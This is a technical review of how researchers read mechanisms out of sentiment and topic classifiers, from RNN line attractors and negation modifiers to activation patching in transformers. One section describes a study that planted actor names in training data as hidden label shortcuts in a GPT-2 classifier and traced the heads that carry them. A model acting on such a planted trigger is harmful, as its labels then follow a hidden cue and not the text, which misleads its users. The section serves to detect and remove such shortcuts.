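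The researchers then looked for fixed points. Let F be the network's update, which turns the previous hidden state and the next word's vector into the new hidden state. A fixed point is a state h* that doesn't change when the word vector is all zeros:

F(h*, 0) = h*

They started from states that the network had reached while reading reviews, and adjusted each one by gradient descent until the network's update hardly changed it. They found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a single curve. The curve ran in roughly the same direction as the weights that turn the final hidden state into the logit, so moving along it raises or lowers the logit.

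Such a curve is a line attractor. A state pushed slightly off the line soon returns to it, but a state pushed along the line stays at its new position. The network can therefore store one number as a position on the line, and in these classifiers that number is a running total of sentiment. "Amazing" moves the state towards the positive end, "horrible" towards the negative end, and neutral words hardly move it.

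### Why this resembles a bag-of-words model

Near a fixed point, a linear formula approximates the update. Let d(t) be the difference between the hidden state and the fixed point after word t, and let x(t) be that word's vector:

d(t) ≈ J·d(t−1) + K·x(t)

The matrix J describes how one more step changes an earlier displacement. The matrix K, the network's input sensitivity, describes how its state responds to the new word. Applying the formula repeatedly over a whole review gives a sum with one term per word, where a word k steps before the end contributes J^k·K·x.

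In certain directions, J only multiplies a displacement by a factor λ, so λ^k of it remains after k words. The time constant τ = 1/|ln|λ|| is the number of words after which about 37% remains. An average Yelp review is about 175 words long. By the end of one, practically nothing remains of the displacement if λ is 0.9 (τ = 9.5 words), but 84% remains if λ is 0.999 (τ of about 1,000 words). The LSTM's slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and ran along the line of fixed points. The next two had time constants of about 100 words, and displacements in the remaining directions faded faster.

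If we keep only the slowest direction and treat its λ as 1, a word's contribution no longer depends on its position. The logit is then a constant plus a fixed amount for each word, which makes this a bag-of-words model. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the networks mainly count positive and negative words.

They found the same pattern in all four kinds of network and all three datasets, although the vanilla network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. Strongly positive and strongly negative words pushed the state in opposite directions all along the line. However, the researchers had picked these words by their weights in a bag-of-words classifier. The result therefore shows that the networks treat the strongest words as that classifier does, but is less informative about the thousands of words with weaker effects.

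The linear formula is also only approximate. Its prediction of the LSTM's next state was off by about 10%, and such errors accumulated over a review. A linearised version of the LSTM was much less accurate than the original at classifying whole reviews. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so fixed word weights can classify reviews well, even though the weights derived by linearising the LSTM did not.

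Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, trained one recurrent network to imitate the outputs and hidden states of 20 IMDB classifiers. The imitations they examined also had line attractors, which were shorter and thicker for classifiers trained on half as much data. This suggests that running totals are common in such classifiers, although the attractors were found in the imitating network rather than in the classifiers themselves.

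A classifier with more than two labels needs more than one total. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh et al., 2020) studied networks that sort news articles by topic. With three topics, the fixed points filled a triangle with one corner per topic. The triangle needs only two dimensions because the label depends on the differences between the three totals. "Football" moved the state towards the "Sports" corner by about the same amount wherever the state was, so word order mattered little. The number of times each word occurs under each label was enough to predict the triangle. Bag-of-words rules should therefore suit these classifiers well.

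Running totals on a line or triangle don't describe every recurrent text classifier. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) examined networks that sort short requests, such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark", into seven intents. As a network read a request, its state moved outwards to one of seven clusters. The number and type of fixed points varied with the kind of network and its settings. The states often varied in only four or five dimensions, fewer than the six expected from the earlier results for topics.

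### How "not" changes the words after it

A running total of fixed word weights can't handle both "not good" and "not bad". On Yelp, the gated networks were about two percentage points more accurate than a bag-of-words classifier, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that an unknown mechanism for negation explained the difference. A reviewer of their NeurIPS 2019 paper asked them to at least show what the network does with "not bad".

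Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. When they shuffled the words of the test reviews, its accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, so its predicted label must have changed on at least about 4% of them. The other gated networks lost a similar amount of accuracy, but shuffling hardly affected the vanilla network.

The GRU scored about 92% on the shuffled reviews, slightly below the 93.57% of a bag-of-words classifier. This may be because a bag-of-words classifier can learn weights that partly make up for the missing context, such as a negative weight for "not", while the GRU learned to use context and can't adjust when shuffling makes it useless.

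To see how a network might handle such words, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first invented a language in which ordinary words were worth between −2 and 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the signs of the next four. They trained a GRU to keep a running total of these values. The GRU developed a line attractor, and "extremely" and "not" pushed its state off the line, where it responded differently to the words that followed. The push lasted for one word after "extremely" and four after "not", as the rules of the language required. Removing only the one or two directions in which each push faded destroyed the effect.

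In real reviews, nobody knew in advance which words the GRU would treat as modifiers, so the researchers searched for them:

1. They started from a state on the line and measured the input sensitivity K.
2. They gave the network one word, such as "not", and measured K again.
3. They calculated the size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices.

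They did this for the 10,000 most common words. Most hardly changed K, but a few changed it a lot. The researchers counted every word above 0.1 as a modifier. This threshold is arbitrary, but they say it made little difference to the results. The list includes "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning". The search therefore finds any word that changes how the network processes the next one, whether or not a linguist would call it a modifier.

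They calculated how each modifier changes the effects of 100 positive and 100 negative words on the logit. "The" changes almost nothing. After "extremely", positive words raise the logit more and negative words lower it more. "Not" makes the effects of positive words more negative and those of negative words more positive, by amounts that differ from word to word.

The sideways pushes of all the modifiers lie almost in a plane, since two directions hold 96.2% of their variance. Words such as "not" and "never" push the state to one side of the plane, and words such as "extremely" and "very" push it to the other. In one direction the push fades with an average time constant of 2.6 words, and in the other with one of 4.3. These values imply that the following share of the push remains:

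| Words since the modifier | Faster direction | Slower direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 79% |
| 3 | 32% | 50% |
| 5 | 15% | 31% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo write that the effects last for tens of words, but on these averages little is left after ten.

The network can process phrases differently because changes to its state fade faster in one direction than in another. "Zero" and "five" push the state only in the faster direction, and the effect of "stars" depends strongly on the state's position in that direction but not in the slower one. "Zero" can therefore change the effect of "stars" immediately after it, but this influence soon fades.

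The researchers then tested whether the GRU needs these directions. After every word, they removed the part of the hidden state that lay in the modifier directions, this time using three. The logits for "This movie is not awesome. I don't like it." and "This movie is extremely awesome. I definitely like it." then developed much like those for "This movie is awesome. I like it." The modifiers had lost their effect, but the running total still worked. On the whole test set, accuracy fell as much as it had after shuffling, while removing three random directions made almost no difference.

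This is much better evidence for a mechanism claim than a match between labels, because the researchers changed the proposed mechanism. The random directions are a weak control, though. Three random directions in a large space contain little of the network's activity, so removing them would hardly matter anyway. A more convincing control would have been to remove three directions with as much activity as the modifier directions but no role in handling modifiers.

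### Extra weight at the beginning and end

The GRU begins each review in a learned initial state, which lies well off the line. This state affects the next words much as "extremely" does, so sentiment words at the beginning of a review count more than the same words in the middle. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of the initial state in the two modifier directions, accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points on the test reviews (68 reviews) and 0.23 points on the training reviews (1,150). Removing two random directions had no effect.

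Words at the end also count more, but for a different reason. When the GRU reads a sentiment word, the logit at first moves further than it will in the long run, and the excess fades over about 50 words. If the review ends before then, part of the excess is still in the final logit. Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of every review, to give the excess time to fade, lowered accuracy by 0.05 points on the test reviews (20 reviews) and 0.2 points on the training reviews (1,000).

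These effects on accuracy are very small. A net loss of 20 test reviews out of roughly 40,000 could be due to chance if the padding changed many labels in both directions. But a word's position may affect the logit much more than these figures suggest, because in most reviews other words support the same label.

### A bag-of-words model with context

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo described the GRU's input sensitivity after a modifier as the sensitivity on the line plus a few fixed patterns of change, each multiplied by how far the modifier had pushed the state in one direction. One pattern captured 83% of the variation across modifiers, two captured 96% and three captured 98%.

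They used this result to extend the bag-of-words model:

logit = b + Σ [β(t) + c(t)·γ(t)]

The sum runs over every position t in the review. β(t) is the ordinary weight of the word at that position, and γ(t) is an extra weight that matters only when a modifier is active. The strength c(t) is the sum of α·exp(−s/τ) over all earlier modifiers, where s is the distance in words and each modifier has its own α and τ. The researchers used 400 modifiers and gave each word three extra weights, but the formula in their supplement uses only the sum of the three, which is γ here.

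For example, suppose "good" has an ordinary weight of 1 and an extra weight of −2, and "not" has α = 1 and τ = 4. In "not good", c is 0.78 and "good" contributes 1 − 2 × 0.78 = −0.56. In "not a good film", "good" contributes −0.21. In "not in any way good", "not" is four words away and "good" contributes +0.26, so the negation weakens "good" but no longer reverses it.

A simpler version of the model has no extra weights. Instead, its modifiers multiply the ordinary weight of every following word by the same factor, which can be negative. The fullest version also treats the beginning and end of the review as modifiers with their own extra weights. The table shows each version's accuracy in percent and the share of the Yelp gap between the plain bag-of-words model and the GRU that it closes.

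| Model | Yelp | Share of gap closed | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bag-of-words | 93.57 | 0% | 89.47 |
| With beginning and end | 94.37 | 35% | 89.60 |
| With modifiers that scale ordinary weights | 94.76 | 52% | 89.90 |
| With modifiers and extra weights | 95.40 | 81% | 90.68 |
| With modifiers, extra weights, beginning and end | 95.63 | 91% | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 100% | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | | 91.59 |
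| Vanilla network | 92.96 | | 89.55 |

On Yelp, modifiers account for most of the improvement. Scaling every word by the same factor closes about half of the gap, and letting the effect vary by word closes much of the rest. This is evidence against a general rule that "not" reverses whatever follows. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo note that in linguistic research, too, adding a shift describes negation better than multiplying by a factor.

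The fullest model is easier to understand than a GRU, but with a vocabulary of 90,000 words, it has about 540,000 weights. That is too many for a person to read, though they could check how the model scored one phrase.

### Does the extended model describe the GRU?

A model can close 91% of the accuracy gap without explaining 91% of what the GRU does. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo don't state whether they fitted the extended models to the reviews' true labels or to the GRU's outputs. They probably used the true labels, since they present the models as improved baselines and compare them only by accuracy. A model fitted to true labels learns to classify reviews, so its resemblance to the GRU still has to be tested.

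They also don't report how often the extended model and the GRU give the same label to the same review. Based on their Yelp accuracies, the two models could agree on anywhere from 91.5% to 99.8% of reviews. The plain bag-of-words model and the GRU could agree on 89.4% to 97.7%. Because these ranges overlap, the accuracies don't show that the extended model agrees with the GRU more often than the plain one does.

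The IMDB results give another reason for caution. On IMDB, the GRU is only 0.16 points more accurate than the plain bag-of-words model, and the extended model is 1.12 points more accurate than the GRU. The extended model and the GRU must therefore label at least 1.12% of the reviews differently, and the extended model may have learned something from the data that the GRU did not.

Accuracy on IMDB also depends heavily on how the networks were trained. In the earlier experiments by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the bag-of-words classifier scored 88.53% and beat all four networks, which scored between 86.86% and 87.96%. The LSTM scored 86.93% in that study and 91.59% in the later one. This 4.66-point difference is larger than any of the gaps the extended model is meant to explain.

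The evidence from inside the GRU is stronger, because it comes from the network itself. The 98% figure describes the GRU's input sensitivity, and removing the modifier directions disrupted its handling of context. But the 98% applies to the moment just after a single modifier, not to whole reviews with many of them. To test whole reviews, one could set the extended formula's weights and time constants from the GRU, without retraining them, and compare the formula's logits with the GRU's for each review. This might fail, since small errors in every step added up in the linearised LSTM. One could also fit the formula to the GRU's outputs and hidden states, much as Cotler and colleagues did with their imitating network, although they did not analyse phrases such as "not terrible".

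### Which word rules fit these networks?

The rule "'amazing' counts towards positive" describes these sentiment networks well. It is true as a dependence claim about the logit, and the line attractor is good evidence that it is roughly true as a mechanism claim. The rule needs exceptions for words that follow a modifier, and "amazing" has more weight near the beginning or end of a review.

Even with well-chosen phrases, a rule list describes these networks poorly. It stops at its first match, while the networks keep adding evidence until the last word and count a repeated word each time. This may explain why Murdoch and Szlam's best Yelp list was only 86.5% accurate, although a plain bag-of-words model reaches 93.57% on a similar collection of reviews.

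The rule "'not' reverses the next word" gets the sign of the effect right in the gated networks, but the effect covers several words, fades with distance and differs from word to word. These networks also don't seem to store "not good" and "not awful" as separate phrases, because nearly all modifiers act through the same two or three directions. The rule is wrong for the vanilla network, which gives "awesome" and "awful" almost the same effect whether or not "not" comes first. A bag-of-words rule describes that network better.

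Raising the value of "good" could distinguish the extended model from both versions of the toy classifier. Doing so lowers the logit of "not good" in the version that reverses values and leaves it unchanged in the version with stored phrases. In the extended model, "not" adds a shift to the ordinary weight of "good", so with the example weights above, raising that weight from 1 to 3 would raise the contribution of "good" in "not good" from −0.56 to 1.44.

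## How are word rules tested against the inside of a transformer?

Researchers could follow the effect of "not" through a recurrent network one word at a time. A transformer has many more states to search, because it keeps one for every token at every layer. Its attention heads and its MLPs, the feedforward parts that process each position separately, both add to these states. GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. To test a word rule against such a network, researchers have to find which of these states, if any, carries it out.

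### Swapping a state between two runs

The main tool is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one text, such as "not good", and stores the network's internal states. The researcher then runs it on a text that differs in one respect, such as "very good", replaces one state with the corresponding stored state, and measures how much the output changes. If M is the output as a function of that state, a is the state's original value and a′ is the stored value, the change is M(a′) − M(a). A large change shows that the output depends on something that differs between the two states, but it doesn't show what that something is.

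An interchange intervention is stricter because it requires a prediction of the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes this prediction with a small causal model, which is a set of variables with a formula for each. The tester matches a variable to a location in the network. The tester then runs the causal model and the network on one text, but replaces the values of the variable and the location with those from a second text. The pair of texts counts as a success if the causal model and the network give the same output.

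In the toy classifier, the rule "'not' reverses the next word" has two variables. The flag r is −1 after "not" and 1 otherwise, and v is the sentiment word's own value. The logit of a two-word text is s = r·v. Here is what the rule predicts for six swaps:

| Text | State replaced | Copied from | s before | s after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | flag | very good | −1 | 1 |
| very good | flag | not good | 1 | −1 |
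| not dull | flag | very dull | 1 | −1 |
| very dull | flag | not dull | −1 | 1 |
| very good | flag | not dull | 1 | −1 |
| not good | value | very great | −1 | −2 |

A tester who picked the wrong state could still get the first four results. Suppose the state held the phrase's finished score instead of the flag. Copying the state from "very good" into "not good" would give 1, as predicted, but only because the copied score is itself the answer. Copying it from "not dull" into "very good" would reveal the mistake, since the finished score of "not dull" is 1 and s would stay at 1 instead of falling to −1.

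The last row distinguishes the toy classifier from its twin with stored phrases. The twin might also keep a flag for "not" and use it to decide whether to look up a word or a phrase, in which case it would pass all five flag swaps. But changing the value of "good" still leaves the twin's logit for "not good" at −1, so a rule with two variables needs tests on both.

Editing the words, even with the double-difference test, could not have revealed this difference. Patching also shows where in the network the effect arises, and both of its runs can use ordinary sentences without gaps.

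Some swaps are uninformative. Copying the flag from "not dull" into "not good" should change nothing because both phrases are negated, so a state unrelated to negation would pass that test too. If nine in ten pairs were like this, an irrelevant state would pass at least 90% of the tests. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* therefore concentrates on pairs where the intervention changes the output.

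*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) is the closest precedent for the toy rule. It studies classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. "She has a dog" implies "she has an animal", but negation reverses the direction, so "she does not have an animal" implies "she does not have a dog". Classifiers trained on general-purpose data failed systematically on examples with negation, and further training on a dataset built for the purpose fixed this. Interventions on the best BERT-based classifier suggested that it at least partially implements the reversal.

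The 2021 paper tested a larger scheme of this kind, with too many possible matches between variables and locations to try them all. A failed search is therefore weak evidence against a rule, since the network may compute the variable somewhere the researchers didn't look.

### An actor's name as a shortcut

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* traces a planted word rule through a transformer classifier. The researchers trained GPT-2 to label two-sentence passages from IMDB film reviews. They put one actor's name (the "Good" actor) into positive training reviews and another's (the "Bad" actor) into negative ones. The names occurred as shortcuts in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. The table shows the share of test reviews with each name that the classifier labelled correctly, averaged over four training runs.

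| Test reviews | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

The rule "the Bad actor's name means negative" is a poor decision claim because it matches the classifier's label on only about 67% of the reviews (87.4% of the negative ones and 45.7% of the positive ones). It is a strong dependence claim because the name lowers the classifier's accuracy on the positive reviews by 30 percentage points. When 1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the classifier mislabelled every review with the misleading name, so the decision claim would then almost always hold.

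To find the mechanism, the researchers used path patching, which passes a replaced state only to chosen later components. This separates a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through other components. They compared 200 positive reviews containing the Bad actor's name with copies containing a random name of the same gender and number of tokens. For each patch, they measured how much the difference between the two labels' logits changed.

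Head 2 in layer 11 had the largest direct effect, followed by heads 10 and 6 in layer 10. These are the last two layers (numbering starts at 0). No MLP had a notable direct effect. But when the researchers patched components only along paths through these heads, the ones that mattered were mainly MLPs, especially the one in the first layer. They conclude that the MLPs add information about the actor at the name's position, and that the heads read it there and, at the end of the prompt, add evidence for a label.

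They then tested whether this route is enough to produce the effect. They ran the model on reviews with a random name, but replaced the states along the route, from the first MLP through the heads to the output, with those the Bad actor's name had produced. On positive reviews, the name lowers accuracy from 83.1% to 63.5%, and the inserted states lowered it to 72.1%. On negative reviews, the name raises accuracy from 72.2% to 88.8%, and the inserted states raised it to 83.6%. The researchers calculate that the route reproduces 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative reviews, so it is part of the mechanism, but a sizeable share of the effect takes another path.

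Disabling the heads removed more of the effect than this. The average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 percentage points to 6, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. The heads probably also receive information about the name from later MLPs, which the tested route leaves out. The repair was less complete for negative reviews with the Good actor's name, where accuracy rose from 31.6% to 61.8%, still well below the 73.1% with the original names. The main patching experiment used only the Bad actor, so other heads may contribute to the effect of the Good actor's name.

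The paper describes the heads as making premature decisions, before the model has processed the complete input. The evidence at the name's position does form early, and it can't reflect the rest of the review because each position in GPT-2 receives information only from earlier positions. But the heads add this evidence to the output in the last two layers, at the end of the prompt, where information from the whole review is available. Early evidence is also not enough to identify a shortcut, because ordinary sentiment words can produce it too. In "good cast, awful script", "good" can supply evidence for "positive" before "awful" has occurred.

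The researchers also turned their finding into an attribution method. For each token, the method multiplies the attention from a selected head by the label evidence that the head would extract from the token's state, then sums the results over the selected heads. It needs one run of the network, whereas LIME needed runs on 3,000 altered copies of the text. In "4/10", it gives "10" a higher score than "4" because the state at "10" is the first that can reflect both numbers. The researchers warn that a full stop could get a high score only because its state has collected information from the sentence. A word rule built from such scores, like one from J-Miner, could therefore include a word that isn't responsible for the prediction.

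### Where does "not" take effect?

Unlike an actor's name, which can affect a sentiment prediction on its own, "not" acts through another word. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, looked for the layers in which GPT-2 handles each kind of word. The model had not been trained to classify sentiment, so Hatua fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to the states in its last layer. The probe correctly classified 95% of unseen sentences. For pairs such as "The movie was good" and "The movie was not good", Hatua replaced GPT-2's activations one layer at a time and measured the change in the probe's output.

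Swapping a positive word for a negative one had its strongest effects in layers 0 to 3. These effects were concentrated at the word's own position and hardly depended on the rest of the sentence. In another 8,000 pairs, which tested negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and other kinds of context, 46% of the total effect came from layers 8 to 11, 39% from layers 4 to 7 and 15% from layers 0 to 3. Hatua had expected context to matter most in the middle layers. The results suggest that GPT-2 first encodes each sentiment word's usual value and adjusts it for context much later.

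The evidence for this order is weaker than it looks. The probe reads the last layer, so a change patched in near that layer passes through few later layers that could weaken it. Patches would therefore tend to have larger effects in later layers even if GPT-2 had combined "not" with "good" much earlier. Two of the reported results also conflict, if they use the same measure. Seven of 15 kinds of context reportedly have their strongest effect in layers 0 to 2, but 13 reportedly have their three strongest effects in layers 9 to 11. A sentiment classifier built on GPT-2 might also use different information than the probe does.

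Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied larger models on sentences with a missing last word, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They put 162 questions into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts, each pair having one prompt with "not" and one without. A model was correct on a prompt if it gave that prompt's answer a higher logit than the answer to the other prompt in the pair.

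| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without "not" | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Correct with "not" | 50.5 | 45.2 |
| "Not" shifts the logits towards the right answer | 97.4 | 95.1 |
| Correct with "not", later attention blocked | 67.8 | 65.9 |

The models almost always respond to "not", but often too weakly to change the answer. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention from a given layer onwards, so that each token could receive information only from itself and the first token of the prompt. This raised accuracy on the negated prompts by 17 percentage points in Llama and 21 in Mistral. These figures are for the best starting layer in each model, so they somewhat overstate the improvement. Still, the result supports the researchers' conclusion that some later attention heads promote the familiar answer and override the negation.

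They then compared two accounts of how the models arrive at the right answer. In the suppression account, the model promotes every answer that fits the question and then suppresses the answers that "not" excludes. In the construction account, the model builds a state for the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" directly.

Information about "not" reaches the negated word early. By layer 4, a linear classifier could detect almost perfectly, from the state at that word, whether the prompt contained "not". This shows only that the state encodes "not", so Zhou and colleagues also intervened on attention to test whether the model uses that information. In Llama, blocking attention around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on the negated prompts, while blocking it around layer 17 raised accuracy. Replacing the attention outputs with those from the prompt without "not" also suggested that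 the middle layers matter.

To choose between the two accounts, Zhou and colleagues converted the attention outputs in layers 10 to 18 into vocabulary words. When the negated word was "gas", the outputs promoted "solid", and for "in Asia" they promoted "America". Another language model judged the ten most promoted words at each layer and found at least one that fitted the negated phrase in more than 80% of examples. It found a word related to the excluded concept among the most suppressed words in just over 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms, but mainly construction.

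The interventions are good evidence that the middle layers matter for negation, but the evidence for construction is weaker. With ten words taken from each of nine layers, every example has 90 chances of a match. The researchers also inspected later features by hand for about 20 prompts, and found interpretable features that promote the right answer for only eight prompts.

The results show that a claim about mechanism can be true of part of a network while the matching claim about the model's decisions is false. Some components process "not" correctly, but a rule predicting that the model answers correctly whenever "not" occurs would be wrong on about half of the prompts. These models fill in blanks, and two-label sentiment classification is simpler because "not positive" leaves only one label.

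Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a negation rule by reading the weights of a six-layer transformer trained on simple stories. The transformer uses an unusual kind of MLP whose outputs are weighted sums of products of two inputs. The toy classifier's r·v is a product of this kind. One feature raises the probability of words such as "good" and "safe". It activates when "not" occurs in a context that would otherwise favour negative words, and neither the word nor the context is enough by itself.

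The weights also show how the layer produces this condition. Any product is the difference of two squares:

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

Let a be 1 if "not" is present and b be 1 if the context is negative. The squares cancel to give 0 when only the context is negative, and the result is 1 when "not" is present too. Pearce and colleagues found the same pattern in the feature's weights, where a large positive term and a large negative term cancel unless "not" is present. When the feature was active, its strength had a correlation of 0.66 with the value calculated from these two terms, so a lot of the variation comes from elsewhere. They say they cherry-picked the example, so it shows that a transformer can learn a condition on "not" that people can read from its weights, but not how often this happens.

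### Rules read from attention weights

Friedman and colleagues also worked from weights when they derived skip-gram, absence and counting rules for GPT-2 small. They used two scores to work out what activates each feature in an attention head's output. An earlier token's value score measures how much the feature rises if the head attends to that token. The attention score measures how strongly the head attends to it from the current token. For one feature, "If" has a high value score and the head attends from "then" to "If", which gives the skip-gram rule "If" … "then".

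Absence rules arise because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose that, before normalization, "://" has a weight of 3 and the other tokens have a combined weight of 1. If "://" has a value of 1 and the others have values of 0, the feature's strength is 3/4. Adding "twitter" with a weight of 4 and a value of 0 lowers the strength to 3/8, although "://" and "com" are still there. The same arithmetic produces counting rules. If each "games" has a weight of 1 and a value of 1, and the rest of the text has a combined weight of 3 and values of 0, one occurrence gives 1/4, two give 2/5 and three give 1/2.

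There are about 604 million possible pairs of input features, so Friedman and colleagues narrowed the search to 10,000 pairs for each output feature. They ranked these pairs by score or by a gradient computed on a few examples. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. The fit was generally worse in later layers, and the features there needed more rules.

They also searched the weights for other words that weaken a feature as "twitter" does, which they call distractors. Over a quarter of first-layer features had one according to the paper's abstract, and over a third according to its introduction. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram also contained its distractor, and the feature was weaker on average in those examples. When they added one to four copies of the distractor to the beginning of other texts, each copy weakened the feature further.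 This is direct evidence that the feature depends on the word's absence, at least in the first layer, where they ran this test.

The choice of test examples makes the good fit of the skip-gram rules less certain. Half were the texts that activated a feature most strongly, and half were random texts that did not activate it at all. A random text seldom comes close to matching a rule, so the test exposes few of the mistakes that an overly broad rule would make. Testing "good means positive" on glowing reviews and random news articles would have the same flaw, since hardly any of the texts would contain "not good". Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours recall, the share of active cases that a rule finds, over precision.

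These rules are also far from a readable account of a classifier. The dictionary trained for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has 2,048 features, so 100 rules per feature would come to more than 29 million. The input features correspond directly to tokens only in the first layer. Later features depend on context and on the MLPs, which the rules leave out. GPT-2 also predicts the next word rather than a label. Explaining a classifier built on it would still require tracing the features through the later layers to the label's logit.

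### Unnatural states and rival accounts

Patching puts a network in a state that no ordinary text produces. After the flag swap in the toy example, the classifier's input is "very good" but its flag is the one for "not". This does no harm there, because s depends only on the flag and the value. In a transformer, later components may receive information about both "very" and the flag, and respond in ways they never would to ordinary text. Hatua cites 2024 work by Makelov and others, who found interventions that seemed to reveal a mechanism but actually activated a backup pathway. The opposite mistake is also possible. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* notes that later heads can compensate for disabled ones, which makes the disabled heads look less important than they are.

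Researchers who use these methods try to keep the disturbance small. The actor study compares names of the same length and gender, so most of each review is identical in the two runs. Zhou and colleagues report that even without blocking, 79.5% of the last token's attention in Llama and 78.0% in Mistral goes to the two tokens they leave available. That makes their intervention milder than removing heads, although the remaining fifth of the attention may be unusually important. A control swap checks for disturbance more directly. Copying the supposed flag from "truly good" into "very good" should change nothing, so if the output changes, the swap itself is disturbing the network.

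Patching can also leave several incompatible rules standing. Suppose one researcher thinks that "not" reverses a word's value, and another thinks that it moves the value two points towards the opposite label. Both predict −1 for "not good" and 1 for "not dull", so every flag swap between "good" and "dull" supports both. Stronger words separate them:

| Text | Reversal | Two-point shift |
|---|---|---|
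| not good | −1 | −1 |
| not dull | 1 | 1 |
| not great | −2 | 0 |
| not awful | 2 | 0 |

A defender of causal abstraction can fairly reply that some rival accounts differ only in detail, provided they agree on every swap that the rule covers. For example, a classifier that multiplies by −1 and one that looks up the reversed value both follow the rule "'not' reverses the next word", and a reader may not care which method the classifier uses. This reply doesn't apply to reversal and shift, because they predict different outputs for "not great".

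### Fast estimates of patching

Full activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Many researchers therefore use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from a single gradient calculation. It multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to a state by δ, the change in that state. The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly as the state changes by δ.

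The toy classifier shows how an estimate based on the slope can go wrong. Swapping the flag in "not good" moves s from −1 to 1 and raises the probability of "positive" from 0.269 to 0.731, a rise of 0.462. The slope of the probability at s = −1 is 0.197, so the estimated rise for a change of 2 in s is 0.393, which is too low. Adding a term for the curvature at that point gives 0.575, which is too high and has a larger error. Splitting the change into two steps and correcting each for curvature gives 0.492, the closest of the three estimates.

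In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured these errors in language models. They compared the estimates with full patching for the five components that had the largest true effects, and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the error of plain attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69%. The table shows four of these combinations, along with corrections that use curvature.

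| Model and task | Plain estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, predicting a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2, comparing years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M, predicting a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The errors can hide an important component. In GPT-2, a head that ranked seventh in full patching ranked only 27th in the estimates. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than to the patched component itself. They suggest estimating every effect, flagging those with large curvature, and correcting only those. This helps a lot in some cases but hardly at all in the fact-recall task, where fully patching a short list of candidates would be safer.

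None of these tasks is text classification, and the studies of actor names and negation used real patches to find their main components. The problem is more relevant to Friedman and colleagues' gradient ranking, because it could cause the ranking to miss an important word pair.

### When a better score picks a worse mechanism

Even exact patching may favour the wrong account of a mechanism. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual score for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections. The tester replaces the signals on all connections outside the circuit and compares the output probabilities with those of the intact network. The closer they are, the better the circuit is supposed to explain the network.

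Geng and colleagues tested circuits from four automatic search methods on four language-model tasks, such as predicting a name or the end of a year. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size to see whether the one with the better score also gave the network's own answers more often on new prompts. For one task, they instead counted answers that were correct in meaning. The circuit with the better score did worse in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

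A better search can't solve this problem, because the wrong candidate gets the better score. Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the replaced signals, which change the inputs to the parts that remain. A circuit may score well because it works well on those unusual inputs, even if it reproduces the network's normal behavior less accurately. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking switched in favor of the better circuit in 96.

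The score's reliability also depends on the kind of replacement. In a separate experiment on the year task, which used edited versions of a published circuit, the score ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In these misranked pairs, choosing by score lowered performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points with signals from other prompts and 25.5 points with zeros.

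This is a strong reason to avoid replacing signals with zeros, but the evidence about recovering mechanisms is more limited. The check on new prompts also replaces signals outside the circuit, so it doesn't test the intact network either. The score compares whole probability distributions while the check counts answers, and Geng and colleagues accept that the two may produce different rankings. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, most of the losses on the edited circuits were small.

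An interchange intervention avoids much of this distortion because it replaces one state and leaves the rest of the network running normally. However, it shows only that this state has the role the rule assigns to it, and other states may have the same role. Testing whether the rule covers the whole mechanism requires isolating the components that supposedly carry it out, which brings back the distortion.

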